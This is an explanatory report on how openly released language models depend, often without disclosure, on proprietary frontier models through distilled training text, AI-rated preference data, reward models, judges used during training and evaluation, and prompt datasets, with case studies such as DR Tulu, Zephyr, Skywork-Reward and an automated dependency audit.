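# Tracing Hidden Dependence on Frontier Model Outputs in Open Alignment Pipelines

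## What counts as hidden dependence on a frontier model?

Many openly released language models learn part of their behaviour from proprietary ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, which outsiders can use only through the owner's service. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025), which presents an open research assistant of the same name, lists OpenAI models in its main text as the generators of the training data. An appendix adds that 1,000 of the roughly 16,000 examples came from Scholar QA, a literature-search tool whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the default model.

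A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and most are proprietary. Another model depends on it if the frontier model's text, ratings or choice of data helped shape that model. The dependence is hidden if a reader of the release's own paper and documentation would not learn of it. It can be hidden without being deliberately concealed, because developers may not know about it themselves. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced the upstream models and datasets of four open releases and found some links that the developers had not known about.

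### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Post-training is the set of methods that turn such a model into one that answers the question and stops. Developers also use it to do most of what they call alignment, which means fitting the model's behaviour to what people want from it.

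The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce finished responses to prompts. One item might pair "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris." The questions and instructions make up the prompt dataset, which later steps can reuse with new responses.

Many requests have no single right answer, so developers also collect preference data: two or more responses to one prompt, with a mark for the better one. In an example from Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the course that accompanies his book, an annotator compares a bare "Paris." with a fuller answer that mentions the Eiffel Tower, and picks the fuller one. A reward model learns from many such choices to give any response a numerical score. The standard formula for this comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

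P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If the fuller answer scores 2 and the bare one scores 1, the formula predicts that annotators will choose the fuller answer about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

Reinforcement learning (RL) then uses the scores to train the model. The model writes several responses to a prompt (eight, in DR Tulu's case), each response receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer, so no reward model is necessary. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the formula above but replaces r with a measure of how much more likely the model is to produce a response than it was before training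 began. Given the two Paris answers, DPO makes the fuller one more likely relative to the bare one.

Any of these ratings can come from a model judge, which is a language model used in place of an annotator. The judge may pick the better of two responses or mark one response against a list of criteria called a rubric. In Shao and colleagues' rubrics, the judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, such as whether the answer names two particular benchmarks. The reward is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the total of the positive weights. Criteria with negative weights penalize faults such as copying retrieved text word for word.

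### Open weights and open pipelines

An open-weight model has publicly downloadable weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An open pipeline is a post-training process whose developers also publish the data, code and recipe. Adhikesaven and colleagues put Meta's Llama, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in a middle group of models that have downloadable weights and technical reports but limited transparency about training. Their fully open group includes Ai2's Olmo, Nvidia's Nemotron and the Marin project.

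An open pipeline lets outsiders see what went into it, but guarantees nothing about where those inputs came from. Shao and colleagues release all their data, code and models, so they can fairly describe DR Tulu as fully open. Yet they started from Qwen3-8B, a model with a much less public history, and used GPT-5 to teach it.

Openness makes a model look worse, because auditors can find more of its dependencies when the developer publishes everything. A developer who publishes only weights may seem to have borrowed nothing. Adhikesaven and colleagues therefore warn against ranking models by the number of dependencies, and they treat their own counts as a lower bound.

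### Teacher, training judge and evaluation judge

A strong model can do three quite different jobs for a weaker one, and DR Tulu has a proprietary model in each.

GPT-5 was DR Tulu's main *teacher*. It wrote complete worked examples, including the searches and final answers, and DR Tulu learned to imitate them through SFT. People now usually call this distillation, meaning training one model on another's outputs. In an older, narrower sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over each next word or word fragment. The narrower method normally requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary of fragments, so distillation from a proprietary model is mostly SFT on its text.

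GPT-4.1-mini was the *training judge*. It scored DR Tulu's own responses during RL, and those scores became the reward. They determined which of DR Tulu's behaviors RL reinforced, although DR Tulu never imitated GPT-4.1-mini's text. This is indirect supervision, a term that also covers influence through filters and prompts. GPT-5 also provided indirect supervision by rating candidate questions from 1 to 5 for how much searching and planning they required. Only 20% of the questions from one source and 10% from another passed this filter.

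Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was an *evaluation judge*, scoring the finished system on two of the four main benchmarks. An evaluation judge need not affect the weights, but it may inflate a model's scores if that model's teacher was the judge itself or a closely related model. This effect is known as preference leakage.

### Which links count, and who can see them

Adhikesaven and colleagues mainly distinguish upstream models and datasets that affect the final weights from those that only guide developers' decisions. They call these "direct" and "indirect" dependencies. This report calls them training and development dependencies, because "indirect" is easy to confuse with indirect supervision. A judge model used in training supervises indirectly but is still a training dependency. Training dependencies carry over from one step to the next, so if a classifier filtered the training data, whatever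 trained the classifier also counts, one step further upstream. Baselines that developers only compared against and papers they only cited do not count.

Scholar QA is a clear example of a development dependency. To choose its search component, Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, had GPT-4 Turbo label passages as relevant or irrelevant to 500 synthetic questions, then picked the ready-made search model that did best on those labels. They did not train anything on the labels, but the labels strongly influenced what they built. Development and training dependencies are harder to distinguish when developers save many versions of a model during training and release the one an evaluation judge scores highest. The judge's scores determine which weights are released, even though they are not used in training. Choosing among hundreds of versions this way starts to resemble training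 on the judge's scores, though choosing between two hardly matters.

How visible a link is is a separate question. Some developers disclose it in the release itself, while in other cases it is disclosed only upstream. For example, Hugging Face used a mathematics dataset called FineMath to train SmolLM3, whose model card lists the dataset but doesn't mention Llama. FineMath's documentation describes a filtering classifier, and only the classifier's own page discloses that it was trained on ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama is an open-weight model, so this isn't dependence on a proprietary model, but a link to GPT-4 or Claude can be hidden in the same way.

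Some dependence has not been disclosed anywhere. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the traffic it attributes to DeepSeek consisted of grading tasks that used Claude as a reward model. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and the account data behind the accusation are not public. If the accusation is right, reading DeepSeek's published papers would not have revealed this dependence on Claude.

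### From writing responses to rating them

The developers of the first well-known open chatbots disclosed where their training data came from. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used 175 human-written examples to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more in the same style, for under $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on the results to make *Alpaca*. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca's responses won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89. The announcement named the OpenAI model in its first paragraph and limited Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade building competitors.

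LMSYS, a group of researchers at several universities, released *Vicuna* (2023) seventeen days later. They fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing site. They then had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. They described this test as "fun and non-scientific". Neither project's pipeline was fully open at launch. Taori and colleagues published their data but withheld the weights while they consulted Meta, and LMSYS published its weights but had no plan to release the data.

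People next began using frontier models to rate responses. In the spring 2023 Interconnects newsletter post *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, Lambert already mentions people using GPT-4 and Claude both to write training responses and to rank preferences. He also complains that no leading company let researchers use its reward model. A chat model with grading instructions was the obvious substitute for outsiders who wanted a strong judge.

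AI feedback became an attractive substitute for human labels because models had become dependable enough to judge responses and were cheap. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert places the gain in dependability in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He puts the cost of a human preference label at $1 to $10 or more per prompt and that of a GPT-4o label at under a cent. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset of model-rated responses, started the wave of DPO training, and AI feedback became the default. Later, when models began to reason at length before answering, closed services stopped returning the full reasoning, so developers who wanted to imitate it turned more often to open-weight teachers. A pipeline with an open-weight teacher may contain no text from a proprietary model and still use one to rate responses.

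The shift was partial, as the table shows. Proprietary models took on rating without giving up writing.

| System | Teacher | Training judge | Evaluation judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | text-davinci-003 | none | none; the authors compared responses |
| Vicuna (2023) | ChatGPT, through shared conversations | none | GPT-4 |
| DR Tulu (2025) | GPT-5, plus Scholar QA (Claude by default) | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash on two benchmarks |

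### Three meanings of independent alignment

Developers who call their alignment independent could be making any of three claims.

The narrowest claim, **no proprietary text**, is that no proprietary model wrote any response the new model imitated. This is clearly false for Alpaca and Vicuna. The claim has the most obvious legal weight because terms of use commonly restrict what customers may do with a model's output. It also bears on whose abilities a benchmark measures, because a model trained on another model's responses picks up more than facts. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca gave shorter answers than ChatGPT, as did its teacher model, text-davinci-003. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them. That is plausible, but Anthropic offers no test results for it and has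 a commercial interest in the conclusion.

**No proprietary judgement.** A pipeline can meet the first standard and miss this one. In DR Tulu's RL stage, the model generated every response itself, but GPT-4.1-mini's judgements determined which ones to reinforce. This standard seems the more important of the two for alignment, since the judge determines what counts as a good answer. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset but consistent bias does not, and if many developers use the same judge, their models will share its biases.

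Using a frontier model as a training judge also hurts reproducibility, because the judge's scoring can change between versions and its owner can withdraw it. Singh and colleagues found that a newer version of GPT-4o gave the same systems higher scores than an older version did, although the ranking stayed the same. They used GPT-4o for evaluation, but the same change can happen with a training judge. The law is also less clear for a judge's scores than for generated text. Adhikesaven and colleagues call it an open question whether ratings used to train a filter count as "output" under the Llama licence, and a judge's scores raise much the same question.

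**A method that would work without either.** This claim is about the training recipe, so inspecting one model's data cannot refute it. A team may have used GPT-4 ratings for convenience when human or open-weight ones would have done as well. Testing this means replacing the proprietary model and training again. Only a successful run without proprietary text or ratings can establish the claim, and only for that setting. The result affects how much credit a new training method deserves, because the gain may come from the model that supplied the ratings. It also affects whether a developer could rebuild the model from data with cleaner licences, though a rebuild would not undo an earlier breach of terms.

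Hidden dependence matters differently for safety, because a method that works only with a stronger teacher or judge is of little help in aligning the most capable model. As Lambert points out, that model's developers have no stronger model to learn from.

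## How does a proprietary model's supervision enter reward models, judges and prompt datasets?

A proprietary model can influence an open pipeline through its ratings of responses, a reward model trained on those ratings, the scores it gives during RL, or the prompts. If every word that a proprietary model wrote were deleted from the training data, searching for copied text would not reveal the influence that remained through any of these routes.

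### Preference labels

Most later work on AI feedback follows the method of *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). The team first collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT, the collection of user-posted ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each one write a response. Three of the 17 were proprietary (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard). The rest ranged from Llama 2 chat models to the much less capable Pythia-12B, because the team wanted responses of clearly different quality.

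GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the ratings more consistent, Cui and colleagues gave it a written description of each score, showed it all four responses at once and asked for a reason with each rating. GPT-4 separately wrote a critique of each response, as a tutor would. The dataset has 255,864 rated responses, which yield 340,025 pairs.

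GPT-4 also influenced the responses it was rating, even those from Pythia. The team added a short principle to each model's instructions to vary its behavior. For each of the four aspects, a person wrote one principle and GPT-4 supplied ten more.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) showed how to use these ratings to train a chat model cheaply. They started from Mistral-7B, an open-weight base model, and ran SFT on about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5. For the DPO stage, they averaged GPT-4's four ratings of each response, labeled the response with the highest average "chosen", and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected". If the averages are 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.0, the 4.5 response may be paired with the 4.0 response or the 2.0 response. DPO treats both pairs the same way because it uses only which response is better, not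 the scores.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times as large and was trained on human feedback, scored 6.86. Tunstall and colleagues were open about the distillation, calling their method distilled DPO and presenting the absence of human annotation as an advantage.

Deleting GPT-4's reasons and critiques would not affect Zephyr, which never trained on them. Deleting the three proprietary models' responses would leave about two thirds of UltraFeedback's possible pairs, since 91 of the 136 ways to pair two of its 17 models involve no proprietary model. A smaller share of Zephyr's pairs would probably survive, because each includes the best of four responses, which is more likely to come from GPT-4 than from Pythia. GPT-4's ratings would still determine which response was preferred in every surviving pair.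 Some of the surviving text would also come from Alpaca and Vicuna, which were trained on outputs from OpenAI models.

*Starling-LM-7B-alpha* (Zhu, Frick and colleagues, November 2023) put a separate reward model between GPT-4 and the chat model. GPT-4 ranked the responses in the team's dataset, Nectar, which has 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million comparisons according to the technology news site The Decoder. That is about 21 comparisons per prompt, the number that seven ranked responses would give. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train the existing chat model Openchat 3.5 with RL. The MT-Bench score rose from 7.81 to 8.09, again with GPT-4 as the grader. Although GPT-4 supervised the RL stage indirectly, its name still appears in the conversation format that Starling inherited from Openchat and that users have to reproduce exactly.

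A year later, Ai2 updated the recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024), a fully documented pipeline built on Llama 3.1. GPT-4o now rated the responses on the same four aspects and scale. Ai2 also included pairs in which one response came from the Tulu model that had just finished SFT and the other from a different model. The final mixes contain 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

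Ai2 also tested whether the choice of judge mattered by having five models rate the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then training one model on each set of ratings. The average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o's ratings, 57.2 with those of the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 56.6 with those of Llama 3.1 70B, the lowest of the five. Differences this small mean little, since changing only the random seed moved the average of Tulu's 8B SFT model by 0.3 points. Ai2 chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast. An open-weight judge would apparently have done about as well on these benchmarks, which mostly measure skills. The five trained models may still have picked up different habits from their judges, which an average score would not show.

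Tulu 3 also used proprietary teacher models. GPT-4o wrote many of the SFT responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to a set of programming problems. Ai2 filtered the data for keywords such as "OpenAI" and dropped responses that contained information about models or their developers. This presumably keeps Tulu from identifying itself as ChatGPT, but it also removes some of the clearest evidence of where the text came from.

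### Reward models as carriers

A reward model's training loss for one pair follows from the Bradley-Terry formula:

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is small when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one. Suppose a labeller compares A with B many times and prefers A in a fraction p of cases. Writing d for the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. Solving for the gap gives

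d = ln(p / (1 − p))

The reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*). If a labeller prefers A to B 80% of the time, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. Real datasets rarely label the same pair repeatedly, so the 80% usually comes from many similar pairs, for instance if GPT-4 picks the more detailed of two correct answers four times in five.

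RL then looks for a model π that earns a high reward without moving too far from the reference model it started as. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the usual objective, which is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference's. A small β makes moving away cheap. The best possible model under this objective is

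π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y a response and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first part does not depend on π, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the same equation solved for r, which is the form DPO uses.

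When two responses are compared, Z(x) cancels, and the odds of A against B become the reference odds multiplied by exp(d/β). If the reference model writes A and B equally often and the reward gap d is ln 4, then β = 1 gives odds of 4 to 1. The trained model then writes A 80% of the time, which is how often the labeller preferred it. With β = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. Zephyr's DPO stage used β = 0.1, for which the formula gives odds of about a million to one. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, but it can still turn a labeller's moderate preference into something the model does almost every time.

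The reward model can then label new pairs of responses written entirely by open-weight models. If it picks A in 80% of cases, as its own gap of ln 4 implies, a second reward model trained on these labels will learn the same gap. The second model thus acquires GPT-4's preference from a dataset that contains no GPT-4 text. In practice, developers usually mark the higher-scoring response as the winner every time. A then wins every such comparison in the training data, and the loss keeps pushing the second model's gap up for as long as training lasts, so passing on a preference this way can exaggerate it.

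It is hard to tell from accuracy figures how far GPT-4's preferences differ from people's. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, it agreed with human labellers on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four datasets. That is not necessarily low, because Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for some such datasets at 60 to 70%, given how often human labellers disagree with one another. Mixing in human-labelled data raised the average to 71.0%, but accuracy on the one test set that had contributed nothing to training only rose from 65.1% to 65.2%. GPT-4's ratings seem a fair stand-in for the typical human choice, but they could easily have a consistent bias that these figures don't reveal.

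### A chain from GPT-4 to Skywork-Reward

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a close real counterpart to the two-step case, a reward model called ArmoRM. ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Its rating data come from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in all. UltraFeedback supplied 240,000 of these, and the training data of Prometheus, an open judge that learned from GPT-4, supplied another 200,000. GPT-4 was the source of both, and so of at least three quarters of the examples.

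That share implies more about influence than anyone can infer from it. People rated some of the other data, including 35,000 examples from Nvidia's HelpSteer, and the component that sets the weights was trained partly on human choices. But ArmoRM's underlying network came from an earlier reward model that four of the same five researchers had helped build, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced more than half of the labels in that model's preference data. No one has worked out how much of a given ArmoRM score traces back to GPT-4.

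Wang and colleagues suggested ArmoRM as a cheaper replacement for GPT-4 in many labelling jobs, and others soon used it that way. Magpie is a family of datasets whose prompts and responses all come from Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models. For its preference version, ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) then took the largest share of its 81,973 training pairs from Magpie, and one of the resulting reward models ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard.

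| Source | Pairs | Responses from | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | people and six models | people |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | eight models, including GPT-3.5 | people |

Liu and colleagues list GPT-4 as the labeller of only one part of the Skywork-Reward data, OffsetBias, which makes up about 10% of the pairs. ArmoRM labelled the Magpie pairs, which make up 73%. ArmoRM itself depends on GPT-4, but a reader has to open the appendix of ArmoRM's own paper to learn this. Deleting all text written by proprietary models would remove OffsetBias and some of WildGuardMix but leave every Magpie pair unchanged. A chat model trained with Skywork-Reward would be one step further removed from GPT-4.

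Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated responses from Llama 3 8B above those from the 70B models, which they attributed to a rating bias. They used the scores to choose the top 30% of mathematics and coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest, so before selecting they subtracted 0.1 from Llama 3 8B's scores and 0.05 from Llama 3 70B's. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, so the correction changed which pairs entered the dataset without changing which response won within a pair.

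GPT-4's 2023 ratings of the responses in UltraFeedback were still in use in July 2025. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, from that month, relied on 240,000 of the rated responses for the larger of its two experimental settings.

### Judges that score during training

Developers can train a reward model on a judge's past ratings, or they can call the judge directly during RL. DR Tulu, a 2025 research assistant trained with GPT-5 as its teacher model, is an example of the second approach. During its RL training, GPT-4.1-mini scored each response against a rubric.

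If a rubric has two criteria, weighted 3 and 1, a judge that awards full marks on the first and half on the second produces a reward of (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. A stricter judge might award only half on both, which gives 0.5. The training algorithm receives only this number, not the judge's reasons, so deleting everything the judge wrote except the marks would not change the trained model's weights.

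Scores from a live proprietary judge are harder to audit than scores from a released reward model. Anyone can download Skywork-Reward and run it on the same responses. A proprietary judge's scores come from calls to its owner's service during training. Unless the developers save and publish those scores, outsiders have only the judge's name and instructions to work from.

Researchers can run open judges themselves, but these judges often learn from a proprietary one. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) built *Prometheus* as an alternative to GPT-4. They objected that GPT-4's workings are secret, that its owner can change it without notice, and that using it to grade four sizes of four models on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. Prometheus is a version of Llama 2 Chat 13B that reads an instruction, a response, a rubric and a reference answer, then writes feedback followed by a score from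 1 to 5.

GPT-4 produced nearly all of the training data for Prometheus. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000. It then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and, for each instruction, a response and feedback to match every score from 1 to 5. The researchers fixed each score in advance and asked GPT-4 for a response that would deserve it, rather than having it grade existing responses. Prometheus therefore learned what each score means from examples GPT-4 wrote to fit that score.

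On 45 rubrics, Prometheus's scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. The test was small, but it suggests that Prometheus, which was trained to copy GPT-4's judgments, agrees with human raters about as well as GPT-4 does. Kim and colleagues also proposed using Prometheus as a general reward model.

Under the deletion test, removing GPT-4's text shrinks the training set to the 50 handwritten rubrics but leaves the finished judge unchanged. If a developer uses that judge to score responses from open-weight models, the new pipeline contains no proprietary text and makes no call to a proprietary service. Its documentation could truthfully name an open judge without mentioning GPT-4. The successor, *Prometheus 2* (2024), can also choose between two responses, and 200,000 pairs from its preference dataset helped train the part of ArmoRM that sets the weights.

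Ai2 used programs to check the answers in Tulu 3's last training stage, so that stage needed no judge. Such a stage still needs questions, though, and those may have come from a proprietary model.

### Prompts from users and from models

Many prompt datasets began as conversations with ChatGPT. If developers keep only the user's opening message from each conversation, no proprietary text remains. Sharma and colleagues did this with single-turn instructions from ShareGPT to compare teachers and judges, discarding the GPT-3.5 replies and having GPT-4 and Claude write new ones.

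The remaining questions are ones that people chose to ask ChatGPT and, in ShareGPT's case, to post afterwards. In longer conversations, users' later messages also respond to what ChatGPT had just written. This is weak supervision because it affects which prompts a model trains on but doesn't determine which answers count as good.

Human labelling does not remove this influence. People rated every response in HelpSteer2, yet most of its prompts come from ShareGPT. For Tulu 3, Ai2 rejected HelpSteer2 and removed the ShareGPT portion of UltraFeedback because the users who shared their conversations had never agreed to their use in training. It used WildChat instead, another collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept the GPT-4 part of it for SFT. The switch addressed legal provenance but not the dependence on OpenAI. When Ai2 left WildChat out of the SFT data, the score on AlpacaEval,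 a benchmark of open-ended questions, fell from 12.4 to 7.5. This removed both the prompts and GPT-4's replies, so the drop can't show how much the prompts alone contribute.

Proprietary models also write prompts from scratch. For Tulu 3, Ai2 gave GPT-4o about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked it to invent tasks to suit them. This produced 29,980 instructions with checkable constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, together with responses, as well as about 220,000 mathematics examples and 35,000 coding examples. Without this data, Tulu's score on IFEval, a test of obeying such constraints, dropped from 72.8 to 53.6.

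In one case, GPT-4o created preference labels just by rewriting prompts. Ai2 had it loosen one constraint in an instruction, so that a response to the new version would no longer satisfy the original. That response can be used as the rejected one in a preference pair without a judge rating it.

Prompts matter more for alignment when they concern refusals. Ai2's researchers set the categories of requests that teach Tulu 3 what to decline. Some of the requests came from existing collections, and GPT models generated many others. Leaving out the safety data lowered the average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7.

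The deletion test removes prompts written by a proprietary model because they are proprietary text, which a simple search would also suggest. Developers who apply the test only to responses would keep them. If an open-weight model answered a set of questions written entirely by GPT-4o, the resulting dataset would meet the narrowest standard of independence, which covers only responses.

Filtering leaves even less evidence of a proprietary model's influence. The questions that passed GPT-5's filter for DR Tulu contain nothing GPT-5 wrote, and it influenced the set only by removing questions. An outsider could measure that influence only with access to the rejected questions.

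### How Skywork's prompts came to overlap with a benchmark

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) appears to avoid dependence on proprietary models, because its prompts come from an open-weight model with no human or proprietary input. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, then the user's message, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. *Magpie* gives Llama 3 only the first marker. Since a language model continues whatever text it receives, Llama generates a plausible user message. *Magpie* then adds the second marker, and Llama generates a response. Repeating this produced 4 million instructions with responses, without any calls to GPT-4.

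The open-weight Llama 3 8B also rated each instruction's difficulty and its quality, from very poor to excellent, so that users could filter the dataset. Deleting proprietary text would leave the prompts, responses and ratings intact.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the questions come from chat models' implicit memory of the instructions in their alignment training, which Meta has not published. This suspicion gained some support from an overlap between Skywork's preference data and RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores a good response to a prompt above a bad one.

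In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Lambert compared RewardBench's prompts with Skywork's by searching for shared sequences of at least seven words. He found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, more than a fifth of those in the benchmark's four main categories. Most involved mathematics or code, but one was a long request to play a guessing game about the user's personality. The main source of the matches was a Magpie dataset drawn from Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert wrote that he would never have expected contamination in a Magpie dataset.

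He thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of these prompts. That is unproven, and the explanation may differ from prompt to prompt. Some of RewardBench's prompts come from a test set called LLMBar, which took some of its own from popular training datasets such as Alpaca. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's instructions, so an OpenAI model's text may have reached both the benchmark and, through Llama, the training data. This could explain only a small part of the overlap, since LLMBar accounts for 36 of the 673 matches.

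The overlap did not visibly inflate Skywork's scores. When Liu and colleagues removed the affected Magpie pairs and retrained, the RewardBench average rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model. One reason may be that only the prompts matched. Skywork's pairs had different responses, labelled by ArmoRM, so they did not reveal the benchmark's answers. Liu and colleagues guess that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's, but did not test this.

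By the same method, Nectar also matches 381 RewardBench prompts, and the collection of about 700,000 pairs behind several other open reward models matches 800. Liu and colleagues had deliberately used only public data and published a full list of their sources. They still could not establish where the overlapping prompts had come from, because the explanation is probably in Llama's unpublished training data.

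## How much upstream dependence do audits of open releases find?

Tracing one chain from Skywork-Reward back to GPT-4 requires reading three papers. A person cannot feasibly trace every input to a language model this way. Adhikesaven and colleagues spent many hours tracing a single model by hand and still did not have a reasonably complete picture. They then built ModSleuth, a system of AI agents that reads the public documents and records each dependency with its source.

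A June 2026 audit reported more than a thousand verified dependencies across four open releases. Most are dependencies on datasets, and the upstream models are more often open-weight models such as Qwen than proprietary ones such as GPT or Claude. Proprietary models still have important roles, and a release's main paper does not always mention them.

### How ModSleuth works

ModSleuth builds a graph in which every model or dataset is a node and every dependency is an edge. The edges have 13 types, in five groups. The counts below cover everything upstream of the four releases.

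| Group | What the upstream model or dataset did | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | supplied training data | 813 |
| Operations on training data | generated, filtered, rewrote or otherwise processed the data | 350 |
| Weight lineage | supplied the weights that developers trained further, merged or compressed | 28 |
| Evaluation and ablation | tested the model or a version of its recipe | 360 |
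| Methodology | inspired a technique | 103 |

Training dependencies account for 1,191 of these edges, or 72%. The other 463 are development dependencies, which cover evaluation and methodology. The term "dependency" is loose for the methodology edges. For example, one edge records that SmolLM3 masks attention between documents in a similar way to Llama 3, which involves no supervision from Llama.

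None of the 13 types is specifically for a model that scores responses during reinforcement learning. ModSleuth finds such judges but doesn't count them separately, so its counts are less useful to anyone who wants to know whose judgement shaped a model.

For each release, ModSleuth collects the papers, model and dataset cards, code repositories and training configurations. Agents extract possible dependencies from them and attach the supporting evidence. They then run a new search on each upstream model or dataset, which is how they got from SmolLM3 to FineMath's filtering classifier and then to Llama 3.

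The agents also have to work out when two documents refer to the same model. ModSleuth handles simple variations by putting names in lower case and replacing spaces and punctuation with hyphens, so "GPT-4.1" and "gpt 4.1" both become "gpt-4-1". Vague names are harder, since "GPT-4" alone could refer to any of several versions. Matching errors can split a real dependency chain or create a false one. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that reconciling names and deciding what counts as a dependency were harder than extracting the information.

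Finally, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the cited evidence, searches the web for corroboration and marks each dependency as verified, refuted or unclear. Only the verified ones count towards the results.

### Why the totals differ

Adhikesaven and colleagues give several totals, which differ in how far upstream they go. DR Tulu, a small example, has 42 edges that connect it directly to something upstream. ModSleuth found two more, further up the chain, while investigating DR Tulu. It found another 18 only when it investigated other releases that share some of DR Tulu's sources, for a total of 62.

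For all four releases together, the corresponding totals are 484, 1,060 and 1,654. The full graph has 9,112 edges, but 7,458 aren't upstream of any of the four releases. Those edges concern relatives, such as earlier models in the same family, that the agents came across in their reading. So 1,654 is the best measure of the releases' total known dependence.

Adhikesaven and colleagues compared ModSleuth's figure of 1,060 with the results of four other AI systems given the same task in a single prompt. The best of these, GPT-5.5 Pro, found 314 verified dependencies. ModSleuth's lead comes almost entirely from the two largest releases. It found 613 dependencies for Nemotron 3 Super, compared with 156 for the best other system, and 305 for Olmo 3, compared with 91. For DR Tulu, ModSleuth found 44 and GPT-5.5 Pro found 46, so a single prompt may be enough to audit a small release.

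| Release | Edges upstream | External share | Edges to external models | Longest chain (hops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 481 | 75.3% | 90 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1,023 | 76.2% | 277 | 5 |
| DR Tulu | 62 | 82.3% | 17 | 2 |
| SmolLM3 | 127 | 75.6% | 17 | 3 |

An edge is external if the upstream model or dataset comes from a different organisation than the release. Between 75% and 82% of each release's edges are external, but most of these lead to datasets, many of which are benchmarks that the developers used only for testing. External models, both open-weight and proprietary, account for between 13% and 27% of each release's edges.

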